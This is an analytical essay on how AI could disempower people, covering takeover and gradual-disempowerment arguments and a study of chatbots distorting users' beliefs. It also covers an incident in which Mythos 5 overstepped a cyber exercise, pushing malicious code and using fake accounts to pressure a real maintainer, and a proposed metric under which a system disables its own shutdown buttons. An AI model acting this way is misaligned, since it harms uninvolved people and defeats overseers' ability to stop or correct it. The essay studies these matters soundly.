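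The optimists and pessimists partly agree. Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to trade, because it could win a war while losing almost nothing and would need nothing that people could provide. They expect such an AI to be a long way off, since a more capable AI loses more by spending its time on minor tasks that people could do. Mohseni replies that people must contribute more than the share they need to live as well as before, and comparative advantage guarantees only that they contribute something. Mohseni's argument is stronger, because a worker whose labour is worth a little to an AI may still use food and land worth more than what she adds.

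They also disagree about how much the law could help. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if AI systems had secure legal rights to their own computing resources, a violent takeover would be a wasteful way to get what they wanted. The rights would also protect the systems from one another. Mohseni replies that the law has to be enforced, and that once people have lost their leverage, enforcement will come either from another AI, whose attitude to people then matters, or from a constraint built into the AI itself.

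Other writers oppose giving AI systems such rights at all. On 2 December 2026, Hoel announced a paper written with Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute (*Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, 2026). They argue that current AI systems don't qualify as legal persons in the way that either humans or companies do. The institute released a podcast with Aguirre the same day, titled *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*.

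AI systems may not need most people, even while they still need some. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group keeps its leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group that controls such an input remains better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else must rely on the goodwill of the AI or of that group much earlier.

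## What it means for people to be disempowered

Whether people who rely on an AI's goodwill count as disempowered depends on which kind of power they have lost. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss.

*Domination* is subjection to another agent. Bales defines it as illegitimate power over someone, because power over people doesn't always disempower them. A basketball coach decides how her players train and which positions they play, but if they agreed to this and she does it for their good, she hasn't disempowered them. *Incapacitation* is a loss of ability, in particular the ability to make a good life by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. *Disenfranchisement* is a loss of control over events. Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

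Each can happen without the others:

| Kind of loss | What people lose | A case with only this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Independence from another's will | A slave's kind master never interferes with him |
| Incapacitation | The ability to live well | Crops fail on a self-governing island |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over civilisation | People run the Earth as they please while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy |

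Under Bales's definition, a world ruled by one human tyrant would not count as disenfranchisement, because a human would still be deciding where civilisation goes. This is odd, since nearly everyone in that world would have no say.

POWER is closest to the opposite of incapacitation, since both concern what an agent can do. But for Bales, incapacitation concerns only the ability to live well, while POWER is an average over goals of every kind.

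Bales also examines an argument that uses "power" in two senses: whenever one party gains power, another loses it; AI systems will gain power; so people will lose power. The first premise is true of domination, which needs someone to dominate. The second is about power-to, which one party can gain without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer can become rich and capable while leaving everyone else more capable too.

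Bales sees two ways to repair the argument. First, an AI might want power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. This requires a system strong enough to control people but weak enough to still need or fear them. Bales calls this range of abilities the Goldilocks zone and says it may not exist. Second, an AI could take so many resources that people had too few, which would not require it to give anyone orders or to be in the Goldilocks zone.

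By either route, large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement is much more likely if the system's goals cover long periods and large scales, with more always being better. A system whose goal is to give advice on a single share purchase within the next minute has no use for vast resources. Bales thinks the existing arguments for expecting such unbounded goals are speculative, and he leans towards scepticism about an AI takeover.

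### Losing influence without a conqueror

Bales focuses on AI systems that actively seize power. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together do the same damage, as locusts can strip a field though each eats little. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop an argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

One argument is that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because they depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas survive only if people repeat them. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, each organisation has a reason to use it, and organisations that keep relying on people will tend to lose to competitors that use AI.

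Once organisations can manage without people, they are under less pressure to treat them well. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some states funded by oil. Voters might try to protect themselves through laws, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. The parts of society that might have corrected one another are all moving in the same direction. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes the result as people handing over power slowly and quietly, without being conquered.

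This is disenfranchisement, and it could become incapacitation if people eventually can't afford what they need. In Emerson's terms, the government no longer depends on its citizens, so they lose power over it although nobody has taken anything from them. Even if this process involves no domination, citizens may end up dominated, because a government that can ignore them can also interfere with them at will.

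*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, whose author had struggled to explain the danger, praises the paper as an excellent statement of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the scenario distinct and interesting but the economic step unconvincing as it stands, because some people would still receive a large income from capital after people stopped earning wages.

This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its economic influence. It is less reassuring for most people, since the critic expects only a small fraction to own much capital. The owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their property rights, so the objection works only if the government still has some reason to protect those rights. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state is meant to cast doubt on that assumption.

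### Influence that leaves every option open

AI can also affect people's judgement without changing their options. Someone having trouble in her relationship might ask a chatbot whether her partner is manipulating her. If the chatbot simply agrees, she may come to believe something false. If it tells her to put self-protection first, she may act on a priority that isn't really hers. If it writes an angry message and she sends it unchanged, she has done something she might never have done alone. In all three cases, she could still have stayed, left or phoned a friend.

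*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for these three effects in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The study came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. An AI classifier rated how far each conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, so that researchers did not have to read people's private messages.

The classifier found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Mild risks were much more common, ranging from one in 70 to one in 50. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. They also appeared to rise over time, though the study could not establish why.

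These figures describe risk, not confirmed harm. A transcript doesn't show what the user believed beforehand or would have done without the chatbot, so nobody can calculate Dahl's M from it. The study also covers only one company's consumer product and relies on an AI model for judgements that people might disagree about.

Lukes's third dimension of power, the shaping of what people want or believe, fits some of these conversations but not all. Users often asked for a verdict and got the one they seemed to want. In such cases the chatbot strengthens a belief the user already had, and it is hard to name anyone else whose wishes the user is serving. But by the standard Lukes applied to makers of dangerous drugs, an AI company is still responsible for such effects once it can measure them.

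Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably than others. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs, and some users expressed regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Regret is the kind of evidence Lukes looked for to find people's real interests, and these users gave no sign of it.

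None of Bales's three categories covers this well. He notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer, which he says raises issues similar to disenfranchisement but is not a case of it. For the individual user, the nearest category is incapacitation, because false beliefs about the people in their life make it harder to build a good one.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

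In a July 2026 test, an AI model made a much more direct attempt to influence someone. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

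*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that covered the case, quotes the institute's statement that a human maintainer caught the code and refused to approve it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

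This was an attempt to exercise power over a particular person in almost exactly Dahl's sense, because the model was trying to get the maintainer to do something he otherwise would not have done. It also matches one of Bales's reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power over people, since the maintainer's approval was useful for completing a task.

The attempt failed, but M may still have been above zero, since the pressure could have made approval more likely, though still unlikely. It wasn't domination, because he could say no and the model could not overrule him. If the trick had worked, he would have had the same options as before but been wrong about who was asking him to use them.

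Järviniemi and colleagues then investigated whether the model had understood that the maintainer was real. They went back to the point just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its own work, adding evidence that he was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it whether going ahead would be harmful.

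After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it carried out the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, the model attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

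These results weaken the reassurance Thorstad took from GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer, because they show that a model can answer a moral question correctly and then act against its answer in the middle of a long task. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the experiments recreate one unusual incident. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that the newest Anthropic model they tested attacked less partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

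### Making human power the goal

One response to the risk that AI systems take power from people is to make protecting that power the systems' objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a way to do this without the system having to guess what anyone wants.

They treat each possible goal as an event that either happens or doesn't, such as reaching the far bank of a river by noon. For every goal a person might have, the system estimates V, the probability that the person would achieve it. In the version they simulated, the person's power is:

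W = log₂ (the sum of V² over all possible goals)

Power is measured in bits, and two reliable options give 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities gives reliable options more weight. Suppose someone can instead choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, for four different outcomes in total. She has four possible goals but can achieve each with probability only 1/2, so the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and her power is 0.

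Unlike POWER, V depends on what the person would probably do, so the man facing a dozen soldiers would have a low score.

The system estimates V in two stages. First, it predicts what the person would do to pursue each goal, given her expectations of other people, which may come from social norms and may be wrong. The prediction combines habit with imperfect choice, meaning that she is more likely, but not certain, to choose options that look better to her. The system then calculates how often her choice would succeed, using its own estimate of what the others will do.

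The predicted person also expects the AI to do the worst thing it has not publicly promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption so that the system gains by making binding promises, though they don't think people really reason like this.

For example, a robot has two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. If the buttons are unlabeled, the person presses one at random and gets the drink she wants half the time. The sum of the squared success probabilities for the two drinks is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so her power is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, her power rises to 1 bit. If she still presses the wrong one a tenth of the time, her power is about 0.7 bits.

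Heitzig and Potham's metric also accounts for Gallow's worry about long menus of options. Suppose someone choosing between two options picks correctly 88% of the time. Under their model of choice, she would pick correctly about 60% of the time from six options and 13% of the time from fifty. Her power would be about 0.6 bits with two options, 1.1 with six and −0.2 with fifty. A system designed to maximise her power would therefore offer her about six options.

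### Adding up many people

To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham give each person a penalty of 2⁻ᵂ, where W is that person's score, and the system acts to keep the total low. Someone with one certain option has a penalty of 1, someone with two has 1/2, and someone with three has 1/3, so an extra option lowers the penalty most for the people who have the fewest.

Unlike A's POWER alone, the combined metric accounts for B's losses. The two settlers start with two sites each, for a total penalty of 1/2 + 1/2, or 1. If A clears a path to an empty valley, the total falls to 1/3 + 1/2, or about 0.83. If she instead seizes one of B's sites, the total rises to 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33.

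Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice between two options. Taking that choice away adds 1/2 to the total, which can't be offset by giving more options to one other person who already has at least two, but can be offset by gains to several people. Suppose three people have two options each, for a total of 1.5. If one loses an option and the other two end up with eight each, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the system would rank this outcome higher. In a large population, small gains for many people could outweigh the loss of someone's last choice.

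A further adjustment discourages the system from sacrificing people's power at one time for more at another. The system also favours better actions without always taking the very best one, as a precaution against pushing an imperfect metric to extremes.

In their small simulation, a person on a grid wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that she could not open. The robot did not know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without knowledge of what the person wants. The simulation had only one person, so it didn't test how the metric combines the power of several people. The earlier grid experiments in which a helpful assistant shut in a bystander suggest that problems are likely when more than one person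 is involved.

For more complicated situations, Heitzig and Potham use mathematical analysis. They find, for example, that the system would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an irreversible command. In one simple model, where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask twice and then obey.

### Would the metric register manipulation?

Some kinds of deception would lower a person's score. If the system falsely told B that the road to y had flooded, he would often fail to reach y when he wanted to, so V for that goal would fall.

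The metric would not detect that A's flattery had changed what B wants, because it counts both of B's sites as goals whichever one he prefers. POWER has the same limitation. A metric that ignores what people actually want avoids misjudging their wishes but misses any tampering with them.

A lie could even raise the score. Suppose that in a drought, villagers would save water only if they expected their neighbours to report anyone who wasted it, but nobody would actually do so. If the system convinced the villagers that their neighbours would report waste, the reservoir would last longer and everyone could do more. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about one another in such situations. They suggest penalising any gap between what people expect of others and what others actually do, which would discourage this lie but not flattery.

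### Would it register dependence?

Heitzig and Potham's metric can partly detect domination because their model assumes that people suspect the AI. Suppose the system itself controls the gate on the road to y and always leaves it open. The gate makes no difference to B's POWER, but in the model he expects the system to close it unless it has promised not to. When he wants y, neither road seems useful to him, so he chooses at random and reaches y half the time. His score is log₂ (1 + 1/4), or about 0.3 bits, and it would rise to 1 bit if the system committed to keeping the gate open. The metric thus gives the system a reason to give up its power to interfere.

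This works only for the system's own powers. If a human neighbour holds the gate and B trusts her, his score is 1 bit, just as the kind master's slave could have a high score. It also works only if B hesitates. If he takes the road to y out of habit whenever he wants to go there, the unused gate doesn't change his score.

Long-term dependence is harder to detect. If people forget how to grow food because the system always feeds them, their scores stay high because the system predicts that it will keep feeding them. The system may also become far more capable than people, for instance by making discoveries only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham mention this possibility, and Bales would call the result disenfranchisement if it left people with no influence over civilisation's direction.

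Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system with two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The system would generally leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, since it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power. A republican would find them undesirable, because people who can't stop a system are at its mercy however much it helps them.

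Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by making the system assume it has a small chance of breaking down, or even of turning against people. It would then have a reason to teach people to grow their own food. How much effort it put into this would depend on the chance of failure its designers chose.
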